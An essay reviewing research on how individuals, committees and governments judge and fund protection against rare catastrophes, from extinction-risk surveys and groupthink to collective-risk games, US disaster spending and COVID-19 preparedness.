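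Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how likely people think extinction is and how much priority it should get. In surveys of 185 Americans in 2022 and 143 Chinese people in 2023, the median estimates of the probability of extinction within about a century were 5% and 15%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A separate survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk gave a median of 6%. Nobody knows the true figure, but these answers give no sign that the public underestimates the risk compared with specialists, contrary to what Yudkowsky's argument would suggest.

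The wording of the question may greatly affect people's answers, though. Coleman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 3.1% of participants gave a time frame of 100 years or less for human extinction. Someone who would never have raised the possibility may still give a figure such as 5% when a researcher asks for a percentage.

The same participants said how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. Most participants set this threshold above their own estimate of the risk (71% in the United States and 64% in China). In another survey, 251 Americans ranked eight social issues. Preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

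A threshold of 30% is hard to reconcile with the rule that protection is worthwhile when *p* > *C*/*L*. If a danger certain to kill a million people would only just deserve top priority, a danger to all eight billion people, judged by expected deaths, would deserve the same priority at a probability of about 0.01%, because it threatens 8,000 times as many lives. People may reasonably reject that rule. They may also believe that little can be done, though 92% of the Americans in the first survey thought that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

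Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be to deserve top priority, and tried to lower that threshold. Half of the participants first answered the same question about a danger to a city of one million. This comparison cut the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. Participants also divided limited resources between preventing extinction and five everyday issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the everyday issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The average was 0.54 without the comparison and 0.64 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

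Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed and may not follow from their stated beliefs about risk. The experiment is only a weak test of this, because the share of people whose threshold exceeded their own estimate fell only from 75% to 63%. About one person in eight therefore gained a new reason to put extinction first. If each of those people had moved by one point, the average would have risen by only 0.12, which is close to what happened.

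In a further experiment, some of the 568 American participants received 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of an outcome by its size. The training didn't change their thresholds or priorities, but it lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%, so a larger share judged extinction too unlikely to be the top priority. The average priority score was about −0.7, compared with about +0.6 in the experiment two months earlier. Participants answered different questions before the priority scale in the two experiments, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of more than a point makes it harder to believe that priorities are fixed.

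### Rare events in descriptions and in experience

In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, which Yudkowsky describes, participants greatly overestimated how often people die of rare causes and underestimated how often they die of common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. Their errors closely matched the pattern of deaths reported in newspapers.

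Residents of flood plains make the opposite mistake. The geographer Robert Kates observed in 1962 that they seemed to treat the worst flood they had recently seen as the worst that could happen. Dams and levees can make this worse, because they stop the small floods that would have reminded people of the danger. Yudkowsky cites research finding that after dams and levees were built, floods came less often but did so much more damage that average yearly losses rose.

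In 2004, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared two ways of learning about a risk. Some participants read the possible outcomes of two gambles and the probability of each outcome. Others pressed buttons to sample one outcome at a time, and stopped when they felt ready to choose between the gambles. People who read the probabilities chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while people who sampled outcomes chose as if rare ones were less likely than they were.

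People who learn about a risk from experience often misjudge it, partly because they take small samples. Someone who samples a gamble ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 5% of the time. The other 40% see it at least once, which is at least twice the true rate. Experience therefore leaves most people too relaxed about a rare danger and a minority too worried, which may be why a hazard can attract little attention before a disaster and a great deal afterwards. A 2018 meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff and colleagues confirmed that people choose differently when they learn the odds from experience than when they read a description of them. Small samples were the largest cause of this gap, but it persisted even when sampling error was almost absent, so there must be other causes.

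A near miss, an event that could have become a disaster and did not, gives people another reason to relax. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions in organisations, found in experiments published in 2008 that people judged the manager of a space mission that had escaped failure by luck much as they judged the manager of a straightforward success. In a simulated mission, participants who knew about earlier near misses took more risk than those who did not. Surviving once is some evidence of safety, but not much. If the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, one safe outcome raises the probability that the lower figure is right only from 50% to 55%. Tinsley and Dillon later found that a near miss can make people more cautious if it draws attention to how close the disaster came. (Accident investigators have found the same complacency in real organisations.)

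Fear can also be out of proportion to the number of deaths. In research he summarised in 1987, the psychologist Paul Slovic asked people to rate many hazards for qualities such as how controllable, familiar and deadly they seemed. People wanted the strictest regulation for hazards they dreaded, especially those that seemed uncontrollable and able to kill many people at once. They considered nuclear power far riskier than specialists did, because specialists' ratings followed expected deaths more closely. Slovic did not conclude that the public was simply wrong, since people may reasonably care whether a risk is voluntary or fairly shared. But dread can also make people overestimate a danger, and more people die if a society rejects nuclear power and burns coal instead.

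Liking a technology can distort judgement in the other direction. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. News of greater benefits made people think the risks were smaller, although it contained no information about risk. The effect was stronger under time pressure. Yudkowsky gives himself as an example. He at first expected AI to bring the largest benefits of any future technology and felt no anxiety about it, but he reversed his view of the danger after studying the subject in detail.

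Because biases can distort judgments of risk in either direction, it is easy to find one that explains any mistake afterwards. In a 2025 review of human biases in AI safety, Davies and Roy-Stang note that psychologists have named more than 200 biases without agreeing on how they are connected. Their own list consists largely of predictions, along with experiments that could test them. Yudkowsky himself warned against using psychology as a substitute for argument, since whether an asteroid will hit the Earth is a question for astronomers, however biased the person asking may be.

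### Experts and governments

Expertise doesn't reliably remove these errors. In one experiment, ordinary participants gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions. The true answer fell outside the range 43% of the time, when it should have been 2%. Training reduced another group's miss rate from 34% to 19%.

Yudkowsky reports similar failures among professionals. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of including the answer, but none of the ranges did. Doctors examined 1,531 patients with coughs and were, on average, 88% confident that the patients they were surest about had pneumonia, but fewer than 20% of those patients had it. The engineers all judged the same embankment, so they may have shared one mistake, and the doctors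 may have leaned towards the diagnosis that was more dangerous to miss. Even so, these results are a reason to distrust very small probabilities that rest on an expert's judgement alone. A probability calculated from long records or a well-tested model deserves more trust.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an early attempt to calculate the risk of nuclear accidents, asked specialists for a best guess first and then for upper and lower limits. Yudkowsky argues that this method produces ranges that are too narrow, because people do not move far enough from their first number. In experiments, paying people for accuracy has often failed to remove such errors, so high stakes alone probably won't make officials better judges.

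Survey answers are a poor guide to what governments will do. A later foreword to the bird study cites a review of 28 studies comparing hypothetical payments with real ones, which found that people typically overstated what they would pay by 35%. Answers also change with the options offered. In Coleman and colleagues' first American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But 71% of the same people set a threshold above their own estimate of the risk, so at least a third gave both answers.

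A government also has ways to correct these errors that its citizens lack. Someone living beside a river with a 1% yearly chance of a severe flood may never see one, but an agency that keeps records for 100 such rivers should expect to record about one a year. Whether officials use such records depends on their incentives and on what voters reward, which experiments on individuals do not measure. A catastrophe that has never happened leaves no records to combine, so officials have to rely on judgement, as everyone else does.

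## Experiments on how groups decide under shared risk

Officials usually judge dangers in committees, and a group can correct its members' errors or make them worse. Majority voting worked well in the earlier example of a harmful project, but only because the voters made their errors independently. Members of real committees talk before they vote, defer to the same chair and know many of the same facts. If they also have to pay for safety, each has a reason to let the others pay.

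### Janis and groupthink

In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Cuban forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy had approved the plan after meetings with experienced advisers. The psychologist Irving Janis wanted to know why such able people had accepted it. One adviser, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, had objected in writing but said little in the meetings. The president's brother Robert had privately told Schlesinger to stop pressing his doubts.

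In 1971 Janis gave the name "groupthink" to a desire for agreement so strong that it suppresses criticism. In the theory, as *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) describes it, only close-knit groups are at risk. The danger grows if the group has little contact with outsiders, if its leader promotes a favourite option, if it lacks a methodical procedure or if its members think alike. Stress adds to the danger. Members then overrate their chances, put pressure on dissenters and keep their own doubts quiet. The group considers only a few options, ignores bad news about the one it prefers and makes no plan for failure.

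Janis compared several fiascos, including the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. This was better than studying only disasters, but he chose every case knowing how it had ended. The conditions he listed for groupthink also don't distinguish the failures from the successes well. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews a reanalysis by Clark McCauley, who looked for eight of these conditions. McCauley found five before the Bay of Pigs, five before the decision to blockade Cuba in the missile crisis (Janis's model of a good decision) and only three before Pearl Harbor. He also concluded that some of Kennedy's advisers on the Bay of Pigs had gone along without being convinced. In 1998 Roderick Kramer, who studies organisations, argued from newly available records that groupthink was not the main cause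 of the Bay of Pigs decision.

A larger study supports one part of Janis's theory. Herek, Janis and Huth scored US decisions in 19 international crises for signs of poor procedure, such as a weak search for information, and found that decisions with more of these signs had worse results. But the study does not show that close-knit groups cause poor procedure, which is the distinctive part of the theory.

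Laboratory experiments give little support to Janis's claim that cohesion makes groups prone to groupthink. Esser reviewed eleven experiments, seven of which compared more cohesive groups with less cohesive ones, such as groups of friends with groups of strangers. In one, by Carrie Leana, members of the less cohesive groups censored themselves more, the opposite of what the theory predicts. A separate analysis of nine laboratory studies found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. In 2000 Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Aldag reports that two results matched Janis's predictions and seven were significant in the opposite direction. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 23 tests, so the two matches are weak evidence for the theory.

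The evidence about leaders is better. In most experiments on directive leadership, groups with a directive leader mentioned fewer facts or considered fewer solutions. In Leana's study, groups tended to accept the solution of a leader who stated a preference early, although the members privately agreed with it less. This resembles McCauley's account of Kennedy's advisers.

Defenders of groupthink theory can reasonably attribute the failed tests to the difference between a few students in a laboratory and a cabinet in a crisis. Janis restricted the theory to very stressful decisions, and Esser suggests that the experimenters may never have created real cohesion. But discounting those tests leaves the theory dependent on historical cases interpreted after the fact. I would keep the finding about directive leaders and treat the rest as unproven.

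### Facts that only one member knows

A group can also make a bad decision without stress or a domineering leader. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a task now called a hidden profile. The full set of facts favours one option, but each member's share of them favours another, so the group can find the right answer only by pooling what its members know.

Suppose three directors are deciding whether to open a chemical plant. All three know two reassuring facts, and each also knows one warning that the others don't. (*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* uses the same structure for a criminal suspect.) Each director has two reasons to open the plant and one against, so they would vote 3–0 to open it. But together they have two reasons to open it and three against, so if the facts are equally important, the plant should stay closed.

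Discussion may not solve this, because a fact that all three directors know is more likely to come up than a fact only one of them knows. If each director has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows, each reassuring fact comes up 87.5% of the time, because it stays out of the discussion only if all three leave it out. Each warning comes up only 50% of the time. Every director sees more reasons against the plant than for it only if all three warnings come up, which happens 12.5% of the time. Adding three directors who knew only the reassuring facts would raise the chance of hearing each of those facts to 98%, while the chance of hearing each warning would stay at 50%.

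Experiments have confirmed the pattern many times. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups in these studies talked much more about facts every member knew than about facts only one member knew. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that hidden-profile groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had every fact. Larger groups talked for longer and spent a greater share of the discussion on what everyone already knew. The figure of eight probably compares odds, as such analyses usually do. If so, on a task that 80% of fully informed groups solved, about a third of hidden-profile groups would succeed, rather than the tenth that a comparison of probabilities would give.

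Other experiments suggest that almost half of groups would still fail even if members shared every relevant fact, because people judge new information by whether it fits their existing preference. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* adds that people fail to discount repetition, so a fact seems stronger when three colleagues mention it than when one does.

Disagreement at the start helps groups make better decisions. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the right one. Groups whose members initially disagreed chose the right candidate more often, even when none of them had preferred that candidate at the start. The disagreement was real, so the result does not show that appointing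 a devil's advocate would have the same effect.

Researchers have recently given the same tasks to groups of AI language models. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 tasks in which each model receives the shared facts and one private clue. They kept only tasks that a model usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only its own share. *Consilience* (2026) concludes from this and related work that groups of models repeat many of the human failures. If so, embarrassment and office politics may not be necessary for these failures to occur, though the models may also have learned human habits of discussion from the human writing they were trained on.

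*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a large preregistered experiment, also tested a language model as a facilitator of human group discussions. People shared more information when the model facilitated, but their final decisions did not improve significantly. This fits the evidence that pooling information is not enough to improve a group's decisions.

The hidden-profile effect is much better established than groupthink, but the experiments cannot show how often it occurs in real organisations, because researchers distribute the facts so that almost everyone starts with the wrong preference. On many real committees, the facts that everyone knows probably favour the right choice.

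### Paying for a shared target

Even a group that agrees about the danger may not act, because someone has to pay. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, designed a game to study this. Six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, which pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, everyone keeps whatever they have left. If it falls short, the players lose all their remaining money with a probability that they know from the start. Ten groups played at each of three probabilities:

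| Chance of losing everything if the target is missed | Average left per player if all give €20 | Average left per player if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Protection is worthwhile when *p* > *C*/*L*. A fair share costs €20 and protects €40, so players should pay only if the chance of loss is above 50%. The groups facing a 10% chance therefore made no mistake with their own money, and for those facing a 50% chance, paying and not paying were equally good.

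The failures at 90% risk are the troubling ones because everyone wanted the group to reach the target, yet half of the groups missed it, mostly by a small amount. Members of a group that narrowly fails do worse on average than if nobody had paid anything. If a group collects €114, its members have €21 left each and a 90% chance of losing it, so they keep €2.10 on average, about half of what they would have kept by paying nothing.

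Later experiments changed one feature at a time. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90% version and compared it with games in which players started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. The poorer players paid more than their fair share. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* used groups of 3, 7 and 11 and found that even very limited communication made players more willing to invest. In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, players who did not know how many rounds they had left responded more to what others gave, and their behaviour became more polarised.

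### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to collect. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players do not know the amount, using 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost money. Before buying any, the students proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding.

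In the simplest version, the group needed 150 chips and the loss was €15 each. In the others, after everyone had paid, a spinning wheel set the loss at between €10 and €20, the threshold at between 100 and 200 chips, or both.

| What players did not know | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total given | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
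| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold led people to propose and pledge more but give about half as much, while uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm.

The reason is the value of one more chip to the person buying it. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have given 135. The tenth can complete the total with 15 chips for €6. Stopping at ten chips would save €5 but cause a loss of €15, so the tenth player has a strong reason to keep a promise to pay. The calculation is almost the same if the loss is uncertain but averages €15. As Barrett wrote in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe."

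If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to each player, or 20 cents with the 5-cent payment, and the chip costs its buyer €1. The ten players together gain €2 from it, so the group should buy it, but no individual gains by doing so. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma. (In some of the race models, by contrast, more information raised the risk, but it was information about rivals' strength.)

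The same arithmetic implies that a little uncertainty about the threshold should be harmless. If the threshold lay somewhere within a range of ten chips, each chip would cut the risk by ten percentage points and be worth more than €1.50 to its buyer. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that cooperation does depend on whether the uncertainty is above or below a certain level. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* also found that every group succeeded when the threshold was known and that uncertainty generally did harm, especially when players did not know the probabilities either. Early signs that others were willing to pay their share helped.

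For most new technologies, nobody knows where serious danger begins, so the versions in which every group failed are probably more realistic. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, in which governments adopted a limit of 2°C of warming and then pledged too little to meet it. The resemblance is suggestive, but governments had many other reasons to pledge little. An uncertain threshold may still be better than none, since people in a later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg gave more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was no threshold.

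### Leaving something for the next group

In all of these games, the people who refuse to pay suffer the disaster themselves, but many risks fall on people not yet born. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a variant of Milinski's game in which successful groups earned a bonus of €45 per player. Most groups succeeded when the bonus came the next day, and fewer did when it came seven weeks later. None succeeded when the money went to planting trees, which would mainly benefit later generations.

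In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues designed a game in which players gain nothing themselves by preserving a shared pool. Five players, called a generation, share the pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for five new players. If they take more, every later generation gets nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another will follow.

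When players decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10, but only 4 of the 18 pools in games that continued to a second generation had refilled. Two were left in the third generation and none in the fourth. In most groups only a minority had taken too much, but that was enough to exhaust the pool. If four players take 10 and one takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool does not refill. With 68% of players cooperating, a random group of five has only about a 15% chance of containing nobody who takes too much.

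Hauser and colleagues then had each generation vote on how much everyone would take, and imposed the median vote, the middle one of the five. All 20 pools survived in every generation. Under this rule, three cooperators can overrule two greedy players, and that alone would raise the chance of saving the pool from 15% to 81%. The share of cooperators also rose, to 88%, probably because people no longer had to fear that someone else would waste their sacrifice. At that level, the chance of saving the pool is almost 99%.

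Voting lost most of its benefit when it bound only three of the five players. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone. Voting also worked less well when players had to take less to preserve the pool. Each 10-unit cut in the amount a generation could safely take lowered the chance of saving a pool by about 15 percentage points.

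Voting protected the pool only because most players were willing to make a sacrifice, and a selfish majority would have used the same rule to empty it. The players also knew that the limit was exactly 50. If they had been unsure of the limit, even well-meaning voters might have taken too much. Hauser and colleagues note that, across 128 countries, more democratic ones tend to have more sustainable energy policies, but democracies differ from other countries in too many ways for this correlation to confirm the experiment.

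### Students, strangers and small sums

Most of the players in these experiments were students, although Hauser's were an exception, since they took part online (Harvard Gazette, 2014). *Quality of group decisions by board members* notes that hidden-profile research also relied mostly on students. The players in the shared-risk experiments risked only modest sums, mostly money the experimenters had just given them. The experiments cannot show whether larger stakes would make people more careful or less willing to pay for others.

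Some features of the laboratory probably make cooperation look harder than it is. Barrett and Dannenberg's student subjects exchanged one set of proposals and pledges, whereas governments negotiate for years and can punish each other through trade. Other features make cooperation look easier than it is. Players know the odds, face equal costs and have no voters or shareholders to answer to, and none of them earns a living by denying that the danger exists.

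Longer games remove one of these differences. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* draws on experiments in Spain in 2018 and 2020 in which groups of six played one round a day for 28 days. Aron Szekely and colleagues, who ran the first experiment, found that a higher risk of loss strengthened the social norm of contributing. A serious threat can therefore change what people expect of each other as well as how much they contribute.

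The number of groups is often small too. In Milinski's game, five successes out of ten at 90% risk is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. If the risk made no difference, a gap as large as that between five successes at 90% and one at 50% would still occur about one time in seven. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, 18 of 20 groups succeeded when the threshold was known and none of 20 did when it was not, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

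## Data on voters, governments and preparation for disasters

Real elections and budgets involve far more money than the laboratory games, and officials may lose their jobs if voters are unhappy. The United States has county-level records of votes and federal disaster spending, so researchers can check whether a president's party gains votes where the federal government has prepared for floods and storms, or only where it has paid for damage afterwards.

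### What American voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) covers the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties. Healy and Malhotra sorted federal programmes into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control, training and planning. They compared spending in the three years before each election with the disaster damage and the vote. They followed each county over time and allowed for national swings, so the results can't be explained by some counties always flooding or always voting Republican.

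Increasing disaster relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person raised the vote share of the president's party by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly one additional vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its effect is less than a sixth of the effect of the same percentage increase in relief spending.

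Federal budgets moved in the direction that these incentives would suggest:

| Three years before the election of | Relief per person | Preparedness per person | Preparedness per dollar of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | 28 cents |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | 14 cents |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | 3 cents |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | 5 cents |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | 1 cent |

The table leaves out grants to fire departments, most of which were a response to the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Including them raises the last ratio to 5 cents. Officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, told Healy and Malhotra that public criticism was partly responsible for the shift towards relief. After an earthquake in 1989 and a hurricane in 1992, critics had focused on the government's failure to help victims.

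Spending so little seems unwise, because preparedness appears to prevent much more damage than it costs. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so that reduction was worth $49.4 million, while the extra preparedness cost $6.7 million. Each dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage in one cycle. Flood defences keep working after that, so the total damage prevented per dollar is about $15, assuming a 4% annual interest rate and a 6% annual loss of effectiveness.

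The $15 figure is rough, and its statistical margin of error alone runs from about $3 to $27. It is also an average, and if governments fund the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will prevent less damage. But even $3 is well above the dollar spent, so the United States was probably spending too little.

### Why preparedness won no votes

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why preparation projects won no votes. Projects that began and ended within one president's term won none either, which suggests that the reason was not voters crediting the wrong president. Larger projects also won no votes, though people should notice them more easily. Voters did not seem to forget quickly, since relief spending had about the same effect whether the researchers counted three years of it or only the last year.

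Disaster relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it was spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data can hardly show whether voters dislike preparing for disasters or prefer money paid to them personally.

The data also cannot separate ignorance from poor reasoning. Someone who has never heard of a new levee will vote the same way as someone who knows about it and doesn't care. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, 2023) notes that early research examined whether voters are informed enough, while more recent work examines whether they are rational enough.

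Voters can reasonably reward a government for disaster relief. In a paper on Indian voters, Shawn Cole argues that people may learn more about a government's competence from its response to a crisis than from the business cycle or the budget deficit. *Random Events, Economic Losses, and Retrospective Voting* (Healy and Malhotra, 2010) finds that voters punish the president's party for economic damage from tornadoes. Cole's argument makes this result harder to interpret, because voters may be blaming the president for the weather or for the government's response to it.

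Some voters seem to reward preparation when they can see it. In the late 1990s, FEMA gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million under a programme called Project Impact, which brought local businesses and community leaders into the planning. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in counties with these grants than elsewhere. However, FEMA chose the communities, so they may have differed from other places in ways that also affected the vote.

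A disaster elsewhere can have the same effect. California's water department warned in January 2005 that the state's levees were inadequate, but the state took large-scale action only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, including a majority in counties that would gain little from the work.

In New Orleans, 30% of residents named levees and flood defences as one of their top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named them as the top concern. The two polls worded the question differently, but the fall is probably too large for the wording alone to explain. Strong public concern can also lead to overspending, and Healy and Malhotra suggest that airline security after September 2001 may be an example.

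### Impatience or distrust

People might oppose long-term spending because they are impatient or because they doubt that the benefit will arrive. Suppose a programme costs a citizen $100 now and is due to return $300 in ten years. Someone who discounts the future by 3% a year values that return at $223 today and should support the programme. If the same person thinks there is only a 40% chance that later governments will keep the programme going, the return is worth $89 to them and it makes sense to oppose the programme. Impatience alone would lead to opposition only at a discount rate above about 11.6% a year.

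*Why do citizens discount the future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) reports a survey experiment in which participants gave less weight to delayed benefits, largely because they were uncertain about the long term. *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2017) argues that people's support for public investment depends partly on the institutions that will carry it out, because these affect whether people expect to receive the promised benefits.

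In *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*, another survey experiment, participants considered policies whose rewards might arrive only after several elections. They only slightly preferred the more immediate rewards. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* warns that standard questions tend to mix up attitudes to delay with attitudes to risk, so some of the impatience recorded in earlier surveys may have been aversion to risk.

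If distrust is the main obstacle, governments could win support by making their commitments harder to reverse, which is one aim of proposals for bodies that represent future generations. But the survey questions were about hypothetical policies, and voters in the county data did not reward the government even for projects it had already finished.

### COVID-19 as a test of preparation

In October 2019, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, and ranked the United States first. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* describes the scoring, which used 140 questions in six categories.

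Early comparisons suggested that preparation had not helped, but in Europe the pattern later reversed. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found that countries with higher scores tended to have more reported deaths per million in the first half of 2020, with a correlation of +0.31 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation of +0.52 early in the pandemic among the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. That correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths.

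*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) attributes the early pattern largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that official figures captured about 75% of COVID-19 deaths in high-income countries but only 9% in sub-Saharan Africa. At those rates, a high-income country with 1,000 deaths per million people would report 750, while a sub-Saharan country with 2,000 would report 180, so its death rate would look about a quarter as high.

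*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) corrected for both under-reporting and age in 183 countries. To correct for under-reporting, it replaced reported deaths with excess deaths, the number above what normal years would have produced, up to the end of 2021. Before the age correction, the correlation between index scores and excess deaths was +0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. It became −0.39 when each country's excess deaths were divided by the number expected if people of each age had died at the American rate. The study used the index's 2021 edition, but the 2019 edition, whose scores could not have been influenced by knowledge of the pandemic, gave nearly identical results.

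A correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the differences between countries, and it depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. Many countries keep incomplete death records, so researchers estimate the missing deaths with models. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced their main source, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, with estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the association disappeared. They point out that these alternatives rely more heavily on reported deaths, which would hide the benefits of preparation. They may be right, but settling the question would require better death records. According to the GHS Index website, the research team included people from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had an interest in the result.

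In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries with complete monthly death counts to avoid the problem of missing records. Countries that scored higher on the preparedness index had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But the relationship weakened when Jang and colleagues analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, and in most years it was not statistically significant in either group. They conclude that the index may mainly indicate the broader capacity of richer states. However, splitting the sample leaves few countries in each group and hides any benefit rich countries gain because they can afford better preparation. The result therefore casts more doubt on the index than on the value of preparation.

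The strongest predictor in the 2023 study was government effectiveness, which had a correlation of −0.60 with age-adjusted excess deaths, compared with −0.27 for emergency planning. It remained important after Ledesma and colleagues allowed for national income. The United States had the best overall score in the index but only the 41st-lowest age-adjusted death ratio among 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues point to differing state policies, early rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public.

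Geography and strategy also affected death rates during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* reports that island jurisdictions had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people in 2020–2021, compared with 194 elsewhere. Five jurisdictions that explicitly tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had slightly fewer deaths than normal.

### Dangers that have never struck

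Floods and epidemics recur, so voters and officials have some chance to learn from them. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that the rarest catastrophes don't offer this chance. In a "tragedy of the commons", each user of a shared resource, such as a fishery, gains by taking more until the resource collapses. Societies can overcome these tragedies by learning from experience to act together. Wiener uses "tragedy of the uncommons" to mean the neglect of catastrophes too rare to teach that lesson. He attributes this neglect to psychology and politics: people struggle to imagine what they have never seen, they become numb when there are many victims, and the threat of punishment is too weak to deter those who create the danger.

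Psychologists have measured parts of the first two causes, in flood plains and in surveys of scope neglect. The claim that deterrence is weak rests mainly on an argument similar to the earlier one about limited liability. Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, although the public often worries more about familiar dangers. The extinction surveys give this mixed support. People gave prevention a fairly low priority, but their estimates of the risk were close to the specialists'.

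Nobody has directly tested Wiener's central claim that societies neglect these dangers because they cannot learn from them. The claim is consistent with California's voters having paid for levees after watching another city flood. Wiener concludes that the inability to learn is a better reason for early precaution than uncertainty is. Uncertainty alone may justify waiting for evidence, but waiting is useless if the first clear evidence would be the catastrophe itself. He adds that poorly chosen precautions can also create catastrophic risks.

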